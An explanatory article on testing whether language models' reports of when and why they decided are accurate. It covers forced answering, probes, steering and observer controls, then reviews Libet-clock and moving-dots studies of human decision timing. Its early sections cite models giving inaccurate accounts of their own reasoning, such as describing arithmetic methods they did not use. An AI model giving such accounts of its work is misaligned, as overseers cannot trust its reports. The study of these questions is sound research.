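# Testing what AI models say about when and why they reached a decision

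## What a report of a decision claims, and how it can be tested

A user can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how it reached an answer. The model will usually give a fluent, plausible account of when it settled on the answer and what it based the answer on, but the account may be wrong. Psychologists have been checking this kind of account in people for decades, and in 2025 and 2026 AI researchers built a number of experiments to check it in models.

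Suppose a model receives a question with four options, writes twelve steps of working and answers B. When the user asks about the decision, the model replies, "I decided at step ten, because of a calculation in step nine." This reply contains both a timing report, which states when the decision happened ("at step ten"), and a basis report, which states what the decision depended on ("a calculation in step nine").

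The timing report is true if the answer was still open before step ten and fixed from then on. If someone had stopped the model after step four and demanded an answer, it might have given C, but from step ten on it would have given B every time. The report is false if the model would have answered B from step two onward. The basis report is true if the answer depended on the calculation, so that a different result in step nine would have led to a different answer. It is false if the model would have answered B anyway, for example because the wording of the question hinted at it.

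Either claim can fail while the other holds. The answer might really settle at step ten, but on the strength of a remark in step three. There is one link between them: an answer already fixed at step two cannot have rested on something the model had not computed until step nine. (Computed, rather than written. A model may work something out well before it writes it down.)

"Decided" also needs a definition, since nothing in a model's output marks the moment. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses the probabilities a model gives to each answer on a fixed list to find when its preference among them becomes stable. The commitment point is the measured place after which the answer no longer changes. Other experiments use other rules to locate it, so a report that is right under one rule may be off by a step or two under another.

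### How a model produces an answer, and how to look inside

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*). Many recent models write a long stretch of working before they answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats the trace as a sequence of sentences between an opening and a closing marker, followed by the final answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits traces into paragraphs. "Step ten" can therefore mean two different places in the same text, so an experimenter who wants to score a model's report of when it decided has to give the model the numbering used for the measurement.

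A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before and computes new ones, called activations. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 32 layers that each produce 2,560 activations for every token.

A model's activations can hold information that its text does not contain yet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude started the second line, it already represented "rabbit" as the word to end on. Course notes from Calvin University therefore overstate a limitation of token-by-token writing when they say that a model cannot plan the ending before it writes the beginning. The order in which a model writes things down is a poor guide to the order in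 which it computes them, so nobody can check a model's report of when it decided against the trace alone.

Forced answering is the simplest way to track a model's answer without relying on what the trace says. The experimenter cuts the trace off after some step, adds a prompt for an immediate final answer, and records the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. Repeating this after every step produces a curve that shows how the answer develops.

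To build a probe, researchers collect activations from many traces, label each trace with the answer the model eventually gave, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. They can then apply the probe to a new trace at step three and see whether it predicts B. Its accuracy depends a good deal on its design, so a probe that fails to predict the answer may just be the wrong kind. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes on single tokens did about as well as chance, while probes that pooled activations across the trace so far could predict the answer.

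Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. While the model is running, the experimenter adds a direction (a list of numbers associated with some concept or choice) to the activations and observes the effect on the output. The experimenter can also subtract a direction. When Anthropic's researchers removed the "rabbit" part of Claude's activations, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit".

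### Where a report can come from

The model's reply in the opening case could be correct on both counts even if the model has no view of its own workings. The model could produce that reply in at least three ways, and only one of them uses information about those workings.

The report may come from the process that made the decision, so that the internal state that fixed the answer at B also shapes the words of the report. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of hunger. A person has a special relation to their own hunger, while everyone else must infer it from facial expressions, what the person tells them or physiological measurements.

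The report may also come from reading one's own visible behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the example of people who know that they like Thai food because they have noticed themselves driving across town for it. A model can do this when its trace is still in the text it is processing. If step ten contains the words "so it must be B", the model can pick out step ten as any reader would. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a person who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading taken during sleep, and correctly says that they have a fever. The answer is causally connected to the fever, but anyone in the room could have given it.

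The report may also come from a general theory of how such decisions are made. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people mostly rely on such theories when asked for their reasons. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may simply have asked themselves why people enjoy parties. Models have absorbed a vast number of these human explanations. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, but Anthropic's researchers found that it had run two computations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had Google's Gemini write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini said it had "read the poem aloud several times", as a human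 poet might.

These two reports are easy to catch because they are false. True reports are harder to test. Calculations often settle answers, and decisions often come near the end of the working, so a model with no information about this particular trace could say "late on, because of the calculation" and frequently be right. Nisbett and Wilson likewise held that people report correctly when the real influence is also a plausible one, and that even these correct reports come from a theory that happens to fit.

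### The outside observer control

Part of their evidence came from a study in which subjects read a literary selection about a child's death, with or without a passage on the messiness of the baby's crib. The passage made almost no difference to how strongly the selection affected them (less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale), yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Subjects who had never seen the passage were then asked how it would have affected them, and their predictions came extremely close to the readers' mistaken reports. This comparison between people with and without the experience later became the standard check. If both groups give the same account, the account probably doesn't come from the experience.

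In the outside observer control, a second model or a person gets the question, the trace and the answer, and judges when the model made the decision and what it was based on. The observer's score shows how much can be inferred from the public text. Song and colleagues ran this comparison on a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. Comșa and Shanahan had argued that a model which infers its temperature from its own output meets a minimal standard for introspection, since the setting causes the output and the output causes the report. Song and colleagues asked four models to write a sentence and judge whether their temperature was high or low, and also had each model judge sentences by the others. The models were no better at judging their own sentences than at judging each other's. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always reported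 a high temperature, whatever the true setting. Song and colleagues concluded that the term introspection should be kept for a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

The control works only if the model and the outside observer are well matched. *The Quine Test* (2026) compared descriptions that models wrote of themselves with descriptions that other models wrote of them, and the self-written ones at first looked better. But only the observers had been working from a record of 90 choices. When the self-describing models had to work from the same record under the same prompt, self-written descriptions scored 0.781 on the study's fidelity measure and observer-written ones 0.771, a gap well within the statistical error. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of models' judgements about language in which a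 close relative of a model predicted it nearly as well as the model itself did, so the apparent advantage of self-report came largely from how similar the models were. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that several earlier observers read the model's input, or were the same altered model addressed in the third person, when the relevant comparison is with an independent reader of the visible output.

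Models sometimes predict their own behaviour better than an outside observer does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The same survey calls the results on privileged access mixed overall. Even a clear advantage would not show how the model made its predictions. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that Binder's model could have succeeded by running through the hypothetical situation and noting what it would do, which uses its own internals without representing anything about them.

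A tie between a model and an outside reader of its trace doesn't show that the model lacks access to its own decision. If the trace makes it obvious that the answer settled at step ten, both will say ten, even if the model has perfect inside access. The cases worth testing are therefore those where the text misleads. Boppana and colleagues found many of these. On questions that mostly call for recall, forced answering and probes revealed the final answer early in the trace, well before a second model reading along could tell what it would be. In such cases, a reader of the text will place the decision too late, and a model with access to its own decision could do better.

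### Bias and precision

A researcher can measure two kinds of error in timing reports, and they call for different treatment. Bias is the average signed error of a set of reports, and precision is how closely the errors cluster around that average. Suppose a researcher has used forced answering to locate the commitment points for five questions at steps 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and three models report on them.

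| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average error | Spread of errors (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured step | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | | |
| Late model | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | +2 | 0 |
| Scattered model | 8 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Constant model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | +2.8 | 2.1 |

If a model always reports its decision two steps late, its reports are excellent evidence, because subtracting two gives the exact step, provided that the lag stays the same on new questions. A model whose reports scatter around the true step is right on average, but any single report may be three or four steps early or late, and no fixed correction can remove the error. Much of the argument over Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people used a clock to report when they decided to move, concerns these two kinds of error.

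The constant model shows why these two figures are not enough. Its report is always "step ten", as it might be if it came from a general theory that decisions come late, and its errors scatter less than the scattered model's. The problem is detectable because its reports do not change when the commitment point does. A test of timing reports therefore needs questions on which the answer settles at very different points.

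### Why a causal test needs an intervention

These tests assume that the researcher knows the truth about the decision, but correlational evidence of it can mislead. If a probe can predict option B from the activations at step two, the model may have already decided on B. Alternatively, B may just look most attractive on a first reading, and the model will weigh it properly later. Han and colleagues identified a third possibility, that the probe is detecting the word the model is about to write. On a synthetic task with several candidate answers, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer. They applied both just before the trace first mentioned a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time. The second was right 22.1% of the time, where guessing would give 18.6%.

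The result reversed when Han and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on exam questions in its reasoning mode. There, they could read the final answer far more strongly than the next mention. The model, task and probe all differed between the two settings, so they could not say what caused the reversal. They think only an intervention with a validated method could establish whether a decision state exists at a given point, and their own attempt at steering failed the checks they had set for it.

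An intervention changes one thing to see what else changes. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, found internal features for Texas, and replaced them with features for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is much better evidence than any probe could supply that the model used Texas to reach its answer. The equivalent for the calculation in step nine is a removal test, which means removing the step or altering its result and seeing whether the model still chooses B. The equivalent for an early decision is steering. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning, and then steered the model along the direction they had found. The choice flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending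 on the model and the benchmark. So the direction has some causal role, but at the low end of that range most choices did not change.

A report can be true without depending on what it describes, and testing for that dependence requires a separate intervention. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a self-report grounded if it would have changed if the internal state had been different. When a model says it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, the report is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned to say this in training. Lindsey also requires the internal state to influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. This requirement is difficult for reports about decisions to meet. When Esakkiraja and colleagues flipped a choice by steering, the trace that followed often gave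 reasons for the new choice. A model questioned afterwards could repeat those reasons, and an outside observer reading the trace would believe them, even though the choice had changed because of numbers the experimenters added.

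## Libet's clock and the errors in reported decision times

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) describes the best-known test of people's reports of when they made a decision. The researchers asked students to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, and afterwards to say when they had first wanted to. Scalp recordings showed brain activity building up about a third of a second before the time the students reported. Most of the later argument has been about free will, but the experiment also raises the question of how anyone could know whether the reported times were accurate.

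### The 1983 experiment

Each student sat about two metres from a small round screen, on which a spot of light ran clockwise around a dial. The dial had the 60 divisions of an ordinary clock face, but the spot went round in 2.56 seconds, so one "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms). The student looked at the centre of the screen, let the spot go round once, and then made a quick movement of the right hand whenever they liked. In most sessions the experimenters also told them to let the urge appear on its own, without planning. Electrodes on the forearm detected when the muscle became active, and the experimenters took that moment as time zero. Within a few seconds the student reported where the spot had been.

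The students did this in series of 40 trials and reported one kind of event in each series. In a W series (for "wanting") they reported when they were first aware of wanting to move. In an M series they reported when they became aware of actually moving. In an S series they kept still while the experimenter delivered a faint pulse to the back of the hand at irregular times, and they reported when they felt it. In some sessions they read the time off the dial. In others the spot jumped to a stopping place, and they said whether their awareness had come before, after or together with it. The two ways of reporting gave similar averages.

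Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that builds up before a self-chosen movement. Libet and colleagues could not measure it usefully in a single trial, so they aligned the 40 recordings from each series to the moment the muscle became active and averaged them. They therefore compared the average brain signal with the average report, not each report with the brain activity behind the same movement.

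| Event | Average time | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, series with some planning | −1,025 ms | muscle activity |
| Readiness potential begins, most series without planning | −535 ms | muscle activity |
| W, reported wanting to move | −204 ms | muscle activity |
| M, reported moving | −86 ms | muscle activity |
| S, reported feeling the pulse | −47 ms | the pulse |

In most of the series without planning, the brain signal began on average about 350 ms before W. In five other series it began much later, only 87 ms before W. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of intending it. These averages come from five students, and W varied widely between sessions. The mean W was 54 ms before the movement in one session and 422 ms before it in another student's session.

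In the last row of the table (S), the students reported feeling the pulse, on average, before it happened. They couldn't have felt it before it arrived, so this must be an error in using the clock. They also reported moving before their muscles were active (M). Libet and colleagues suggested that M might reflect awareness of the brain's outgoing command instead of sensation from the hand. That may be right, but the error in S accounts for about half of how early M is.

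### Correcting W with the skin pulse

Libet and colleagues included the S series to measure this kind of error. They knew when each pulse had occurred, so they could estimate a student's bias from the average error in S and subtract it from W. Subtracting the average S of −47 ms from the average W of −204 ms gives −157 ms, which they rounded to about −150 ms. They also corrected each session separately, and the direction of the correction depended on the student. One student's S reports were 83 ms late on average, while another's were as much as 217 ms early.

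The subtraction is easier to judge when written out. Let *e* stand for the average error in each kind of report:

reported W = true W + *e*(W)

reported S = 0 + *e*(S)

reported W − reported S = true W + *e*(W) − *e*(S)

The result equals the true W only if the two errors are the same. The S series measures *e*(S), but nothing in the experiment measures *e*(W). Libet and colleagues accepted that they had no objective check on W like the one they had for the pulse. *Decoding time from space*, a review of the clock method by Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), splits each error into the time an event takes to reach awareness and the net effect of everything that then distorts the clock reading. The correction works only if the total is the same for an urge as for a pulse on the hand, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

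The training makes a match even less likely. During practice with pulses, the students learned the true times after every five trials, so they could adjust. For W, they were told that no answer was right or wrong. A student might have learned to read the clock well for pulses without getting any better at timing urges.

Even for outside events, whose times are known, the error varies with the event and the clock. Danquah and colleagues (2008) asked people to time sounds, lights and touches. People reported touches later than sounds or lights, and reported sounds 166 ms early on average. The researchers also ran the clock at 5.12, 2.56 and 1.28 seconds per turn, and found that the faster it went, the later and more accurate people's reports of a pulse on the skin became. Joordens and colleagues also tested the clock on an event of known time, but found that people's reports were about 70 ms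 late. They attributed this to representational momentum, a known quirk of memory in which people remember a moving object as further along its path than it was.

Correcting Libet's average W by the error for sounds in Danquah's study would put it at 38 ms before the movement, while the error from the test by Joordens and colleagues would put it at 274 ms before. Neither is a serious estimate for Libet's students, because the errors come from different people and set-ups, but the difference shows how much the correction depends on which outside event is used in place of an urge. The usual readiness potential in the unplanned series began at −535 ms, earlier than any of these corrected values. Doubts about the subtraction therefore weaken W as a measure of when the urge occurred more than they weaken Libet's claim that the readiness potential came first.

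Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness*, tested whether the clock changes W itself. They had planned for 40 participants, but the pandemic stopped them early and they analysed 25, all women. Each participant pressed a key at will and reported the first urge to press, in blocks of 30 trials, across four experiments:

- **Speed.** The hand took 1.28, 2.56 or 5.12 seconds to go round. On the fastest clock, people placed the urge closer to the keypress than on either of the others.
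- **Markings.** The dial had no marks, or marks at every 30, 15 or 5 "minutes", or marks at every single minute with the fives picked out. With marks only every 30 minutes, people placed the urge earlier than with no marks or with marks every 5.
- **Length of the hand.** Hands of 8, 10 and 13 mm made no detectable difference.
- **Size of the dial.** Radii of 10.5, 17.5 and 23.5 mm made no detectable difference either.

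The marks on the dial are unlikely to have changed when people's urges arose, so part of the difference in W, the reported time of the urge, comes from the clock. Pockett and Miller had earlier judged the clock more favorably. Of the seven features they varied, only whether people reported the start or the end of their movement made a difference. But their participants were reporting M, the time of the movement, so the result doesn't show whether the other features affect W.

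Ivanof and colleagues also found that people who gave early W reports in one block tended to give early ones in most others, except on the fastest clock, so the reports are not noise. A person may have a steady lag, as astronomers discovered when they timed stars crossing a line in the telescope. In 1796 the Greenwich observatory dismissed an assistant, David Kinnebrook, because his times did not match his superior's. Friedrich Bessel later showed that trained observers' times differ from one another by a personal amount. Such a lag would do little harm if researchers could measure it, as they can for stars and sounds.

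Individual reports are also imprecise. Han, Steinborn and Cao cite work by Miller and colleagues in which one person's reports of when a sound occurred typically had a standard deviation of about 111 ms. Averaging 40 such reports reduces the uncertainty of the mean to about 18 ms (111 divided by the square root of 40), so the clock can give a precise-looking average even though any single report may be off by a tenth of a second. Reports of decision times were worse, with between 10% and 15% falling after the keypress that the decision was supposed to produce.

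The clock is still useful for timing outside events. Sanford played sounds of different loudness against background noise and had people either react to them or time them on a clock. Louder sounds produced both faster reactions and earlier clock reports, which would not have happened if the reports were mere guesses. Researchers can also correct a known error, or cancel it by comparing two conditions in which it stays the same. But applying a calibration on sounds or pulses to urges requires a further assumption that nobody has been able to test. Researchers have tried to get around this by checking reported decision times against choices and reaction times, as in a study with moving dots. With language models, they can go further and plant an internal event at a known time.

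### Reports that change after the movement

If people read W off an experience they had before the movement, nothing that happens after the movement should systematically affect it. Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, played people a beep 5 to 60 ms after they acted, as misleading feedback about when they had moved. The reported decision time increased linearly with the beep's delay. At every delay except 5 ms, the reported decision came after the muscles had started the movement. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand either directly or on video delayed by 120 ms. The delay made the reported decision 44 ms later.

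A natural explanation is that people work out roughly when they moved and assume they decided a little earlier. A beep or delayed video makes the movement seem later, so they report a later decision too. Their assumption would be a general theory of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described, applied to a time instead of a reason. An onlooker who heard the same beep could make the same inference. Still, the reported decision time shifted by only 44 ms, about a third of the video delay, so the seen movement can't be the whole basis of the report.

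The effect also appears when people decide whether they agree with a statement. Isham (2020), in *Temporal experience modifies future thoughts*, had people listen to statements such as "I like red more than blue" and press a key to agree or disagree. The 24 people who reported when they had decided put the moment 411 ms before the keypress when no tone followed, and 371 ms before it when a tone sounded 40 ms after the press. Their response times did not differ reliably between the two conditions, so there is no sign that the tone changed when they actually decided. The statistical evidence for the shift in reported times is fairly weak, but it agrees with earlier work on simple movements.

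Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007) applied magnetic stimulation over the pre-supplementary motor area, which is involved in preparing movements, after people had already acted. People then placed their intention earlier and their movement later than they did with sham stimulation. These opposite shifts do not fit the idea that people estimate the time of their intention by subtracting a fixed amount from the time of their movement. The result suggests that the brain is still putting the report together after the action is over.

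A recent online study, *When the Clock Lies*, tested whether people would accept an outside claim about when they had made a decision. After each movement, its 240 participants saw a stationary clock hand and said whether they had decided before, after or "right now" relative to the time shown. The experimenters told one group that the hand showed an AI system's prediction of their decision time, and told a control group that the position was random. They had actually set the position in advance. People who believed in the AI prediction chose "right now" more often, and the effect was strongest when the hand stood 75 ms later than their own estimated W. Some of them may have deferred to the AI when unsure, without remembering the decision any differently. Even so, someone who clearly remembered the moment would have had little reason to defer.

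The delayed beep also suggests a general way to test timing reports. Researchers can change when a public event happens without changing the decision, then check whether the reported time shifts with the event or stays with the decision.

### Interrupting people before they move

Intentions can be timed without relying on a clock or on people's memory. Matsuhashi and Hallett played tones at random while people were waiting to make self-chosen movements. Participants had to cancel the movement if they already intended to move when they heard the tone, and otherwise ignore the tone. With this method, intentions began as early as 1.42 seconds before the movement, compared with 0.2 seconds in Libet's experiment.

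Researchers have to estimate the onset from many trials, because a single trial shows only whether the person cancelled. They count how many tones came at each time before the completed movements. Long before the movement, tones are about as common as expected from the schedule. Closer to it, many are missing, because people who heard a tone then were already intending to move and cancelled. Just before the movement, tones are common again, because people hear them too late to stop. The start of the gap gives the onset of the intention, and the end gives the point of no return.

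Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, used both the clock and the tone method on the same 12 people. In the tone version, participants looked at pictures of landscapes and pressed a button with either hand to move to the next. For one participant, the schedule would have placed about seven tones at a certain interval before a press, but the participant ignored only two and went on to press, so the other five presses appeared to have been cancelled. On average, the tone method put the start of intending 2.17 seconds before the press, and the clock put it 0.145 seconds before. The tone method gave the earlier time for all 12 participants.

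A gap of two seconds is far too big to be explained by the clock errors described above. These same participants were only about 88 ms late when they used the clock to time a sound. Verbaarschot and colleagues prefer the explanation that both methods detect the same intention at different stages. A person who is asked whether they intend to move may be able to say yes well before they would notice the intention unprompted.

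But half of the participants found it difficult to judge whether they had been intending to press, and three said that the tone sometimes set off a feeling of intending. A cautious person might also cancel at the slightest inclination to press. People did ignore tones that came early enough, so the tone does not always create an intention. Still, nobody has independently measured when the intention began, in this task or in Libet's. People who are interrupted do not need to remember a time, but they still have to decide what counts as intending.

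### Whether there is a single moment to report

Perhaps the two methods disagree because there is no exact moment of awareness to measure. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued in *Time and the Observer* (1992) that the brain has no single place where everything comes together to become conscious. Processing goes on in many places at once, and over fractions of a second there may be no fact about exactly when a person became aware of something. A clock would hide this, because people have to name one position whether or not their experience had one moment. Han, Steinborn and Cao similarly object that the clock favours theories in which mental events happen one after another. Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, also think that awareness of an intention builds up gradually, and that people asked for a clock time report only its final stage.

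A different challenge concerns the brain signal. Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that, when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, slow random fluctuations in brain activity help determine when they move, with movement occurring when the activity crosses a threshold. Activity that drifts slowly must usually have been fairly high just before it crossed, and somewhat lower before that. When researchers align many such crossings to the movement and average the preceding activity, the average therefore climbs towards the movement and looks much like a readiness potential. Similar rises that never reached the threshold produced no movement, so they don't enter the average. The early part of the climb therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the brain had already decided.

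Libet and colleagues had considered a similar idea in 1983. They granted that a random process might reach its threshold at about the time of W, which would remove the gap between decision and awareness. But they argued that something must still have pushed the process in a consistent direction when the readiness potential began, so the brain would have started the act unconsciously anyway. Schurger's account doesn't need a push at that moment, because selecting the threshold crossings and averaging the activity before them is enough to produce the slope. If this is right, the 350 ms gap in Libet's data is not a delay between making a decision and becoming aware of it.

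The random build-up account still allows an intention to begin at a definite moment. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, describe a version with two thresholds. When activity crosses the lower threshold, the person experiences an intention to move. The person then moves only if the activity goes on to cross the higher threshold. On this view, W refers to the crossing of the lower threshold, although a person may still report its time inaccurately. The account undermines Libet's choice of the readiness potential as the start of the decision, whereas Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument, if it succeeds, undermines the idea that W has an exact correct value.

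How accurate the reports look depends heavily on which brain signal they are compared with. Guggisberg and Mottaz describe an experiment by Haggard and Eimer in which people chose which hand to move. Haggard and Eimer measured the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain, which shows when the brain has begun to prepare one hand over the other. That difference began about 800 ms before the movement, and people reported deciding about 350 ms before it, so they seem to have been 450 ms late. Guggisberg and his colleagues instead used fast oscillations in the motor cortex. In their seven participants, preparation of the chosen hand began 194 ms before the movement and the reported intention came 255 ms before it. That difference is too small to be statistically reliable, so by this measure people reported their intentions at about the right time.

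Even when a decision forms gradually, some reports of its timing are more accurate than others. Someone who says they decided a minute before they moved may be wrong, even if no exact millisecond is right. Rough times can also be enough for some questions. Han, Steinborn and Cao point to studies that used the clock to find when in the breathing cycle people act. A cycle lasts four or five seconds, so an error of a tenth of a second matters little. Some questions about a gradual process also have exact answers. If a language model's preference for option B grows over several steps of reasoning, there may be no exact step at which it decided, but researchers can still ask after which step it would have answered B every time, and check its reply by forced answering.

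## Checking people's reported decision times against their choices and reaction times

Libet had no independent check on when people felt the urge to move. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, got around this problem by asking people to decide which way a cloud of dots was moving. Researchers can describe mathematically how the time taken to make this decision relates to the chance of getting it right. If people report their decision times accurately, those reports alone should predict how often they choose each answer.

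### The moving-dots task

Five people watched a display in which most dots jumped about at random, while some moved steadily to the left or right. The strength of the motion, *C*, is the probability that any given dot moves in the set direction instead of reappearing at a random place. Kang and colleagues used strengths of 0% (no direction to detect), 3.2%, 6.4%, 12.8%, 25.6% and 51.2% (an obvious direction). A small clock in the middle of the dots had a hand that took 2.7 seconds to go round.

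The experimenters set the dots to stay on the screen for 0.8 seconds in three quarters of the trials and for 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 seconds in the rest. The clock kept running for another 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and then a beep signaled the person to answer by moving a pen to a target on the left or right. The person then set the clock hand to where it had been when they decided on the direction.

The delay before the answer matters because people who time their own urge to move can infer its timing from when they moved, as Banks and Isham's experiment with the delayed beep suggests. Here people moved later, on a cue whose timing varied, so the movement gave little clue to when they had decided. Four of the five people had also never done a version of the task in which they answered as soon as they were ready, so they are less likely to have imagined giving such an answer and timed that instead of their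 decision.

Everyone first trained for several days. To go on, they had to report the time of a beep to within 200 ms on 80% of trials while the dots moved around the clock. Each person then completed between 870 and 2,030 trials.

### How decision time and accuracy are linked

Kang and colleagues used a standard model of such decisions, called bounded evidence accumulation or drift diffusion. In this model, a person keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Each moment of motion adds a little evidence for right (counted as positive) or left (negative), plus a lot of random noise. The person decides on right if the total reaches an upper bound, +*B*, and left if it reaches a lower bound, −*B*. Strong motion pushes the total quickly to the correct bound. With weak motion, the total takes longer to reach a bound and is more likely to reach the wrong one.

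The model has four adjustable numbers:

- *B* is the height of the bounds, or how much evidence the person requires.
- κ (kappa) is how much evidence a given strength of motion supplies per second.
- *C*₀ is the person's bias: the motion strength at which they choose left and right equally often.
- The lag is a fixed amount added to every decision time. It covers the time the motion takes to affect the running total and any constant error in reading or remembering the clock.

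Write *C* as a proportion, positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward, and let *v* = κ(*C* − *C*₀) be the average rate at which evidence builds up. The noise has a variance of one per second. Then:

mean reported time = (*B* / *v*) × tanh(*vB*) + lag

probability of choosing right = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*vB*))

In the first formula, tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as *vB* grows. The second formula is a logistic function of 2*B*κ(*C* − *C*₀). Its S-shaped curve rises from 0 for strong leftward motion to 1 for strong rightward motion.

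The two formulas are connected. The total ends at +*B* for a right choice or −*B* for a left choice, so its average final value is *B* times the difference between the probabilities of choosing right and left. That difference is tanh(*vB*). The total also grows at an average rate of *v*, so its average final value equals *v* times the mean decision time. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by *v* gives a mean decision time of (*B* / *v*) × tanh(*vB*), which is the first formula without the lag.

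For Kang and colleagues' subject 1, *B* is 0.62, κ is 40.4, *C*₀ is 0.007 and the lag is 0.131 seconds. In a hard trial, with 3.2% of the motion to the right, *v* is 40.4 × (0.032 − 0.007) = 1.01 and *vB* is 0.626. The decision takes (0.62 / 1.01) × 0.555 = 0.341 seconds on average, so the mean report should be 0.472 seconds after the dots appear. The person should choose right 78% of the time. In an easy trial, with 51.2% of the motion to the right, *v* is 20.4 and the decision takes only 0.030 seconds. The mean report should then be at 0.161 seconds, and the person should choose right almost every time.

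### Predicting the choices

Kang and colleagues fitted the first formula to each person's average reported times on the 0.8-second trials, without using the choices to estimate its parameters. With no net evidence, the mean decision time is *B* squared, so the height of the peak in the reported times gives *B*, and how quickly the times fall as the motion gets stronger gives κ. They then put *B*, κ and *C*₀ into the second formula and compared its predictions with how often the person chose rightward at each of 11 motion strengths, counting leftward and rightward motion separately.

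To test whether a prediction was better than chance, the researchers made 400 shuffled data sets for each person by shuffling the reported times across the motion strengths, then repeated the whole procedure on each set. The *p* value in the table is the share of the 401 data sets (400 shuffled and one real) that predicted the choices at least as well as the real one.

| Subject | *B* | κ | *C*₀ | Lag (seconds) | *p* |
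|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 40.4 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 35.7 | −0.053 | 0.562 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 19.2 | −0.001 | 0.790 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 24.3 | 0.018 | 0.227 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 24.6 | −0.050 | 1.463 | 0.71 |

The prediction worked for four of the five people, though less convincingly for subject 3 than for the others. The researchers also tried predicting each of these four people's choices using parameters from the other three people's reports. None of the 531,441 possible combinations did better overall than using each person's own parameters.

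The lags have to be checked separately because the predictions don't depend on them. Adding half a second to every report would change the lag but not *B*, κ or *C*₀. Recordings from monkeys suggest that motion takes about 200 ms to start affecting the accumulated evidence. If this is also true of people, subject 1's reports were about 70 ms early and subject 3's were nearly 600 ms late. Based on subject 3's fitted values, the average report for dots with no net motion came at about 1.34 seconds, more than half a second after the dots had disappeared. So the test can show that reported times vary with decision times, but it can't detect a constant bias, even a large one.

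### Other ways of using the clock

People might have reported how hard a trial felt instead of when they decided. They could have set the clock hand near its starting position for trials they found easy and further round for trials they found hard. Their reported times would then increase with difficulty, as real decision times do.

Kang and colleagues tested this by making up clock settings. They drew a family of curves that all rose with difficulty, from a flattened semicircle to a sharp spike, and stretched and shifted each one to match a person's real averages as closely as possible. They then predicted the choices again, using values from the curve in place of that person's reports. The predictions were generally very poor. One peaked curve captured 88% of the variation in the real averages and still predicted the choices less well than the real reports did. Only curves that almost coincided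 with the real data did as well. The researchers also shuffled the gaps between each person's average times, keeping the earliest time, the latest time and the order the same, and reached the same conclusion. A person using the clock as a difficulty scale would have had to choose almost exactly the curve that the decision model produces.

People may instead have set the hand according to their confidence, which is harder to rule out because people tend to be more confident in decisions they reach quickly. If they had done this, they should have given later settings on trials with 0.2 seconds of motion than on trials with 0.8 seconds, because they were less sensitive to the motion on the shorter trials (for subject 2 the difference was not statistically reliable). All five gave earlier settings on the shorter trials, by between 64 and 401 ms, which counts against confidence. Someone who simply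 placed the hand somewhere near the end of the dots would also have given earlier settings on short trials, but their settings would not have varied with the strength of the motion in the way that predicted the choices.

### Motion before and after the decision

Another of their tests comes closer to checking individual reports. If a person has already decided, any motion they see afterwards should not affect their answer. This can be tested because the random dots, by chance, drift slightly more to the left or right from moment to moment, even in trials of the same difficulty.

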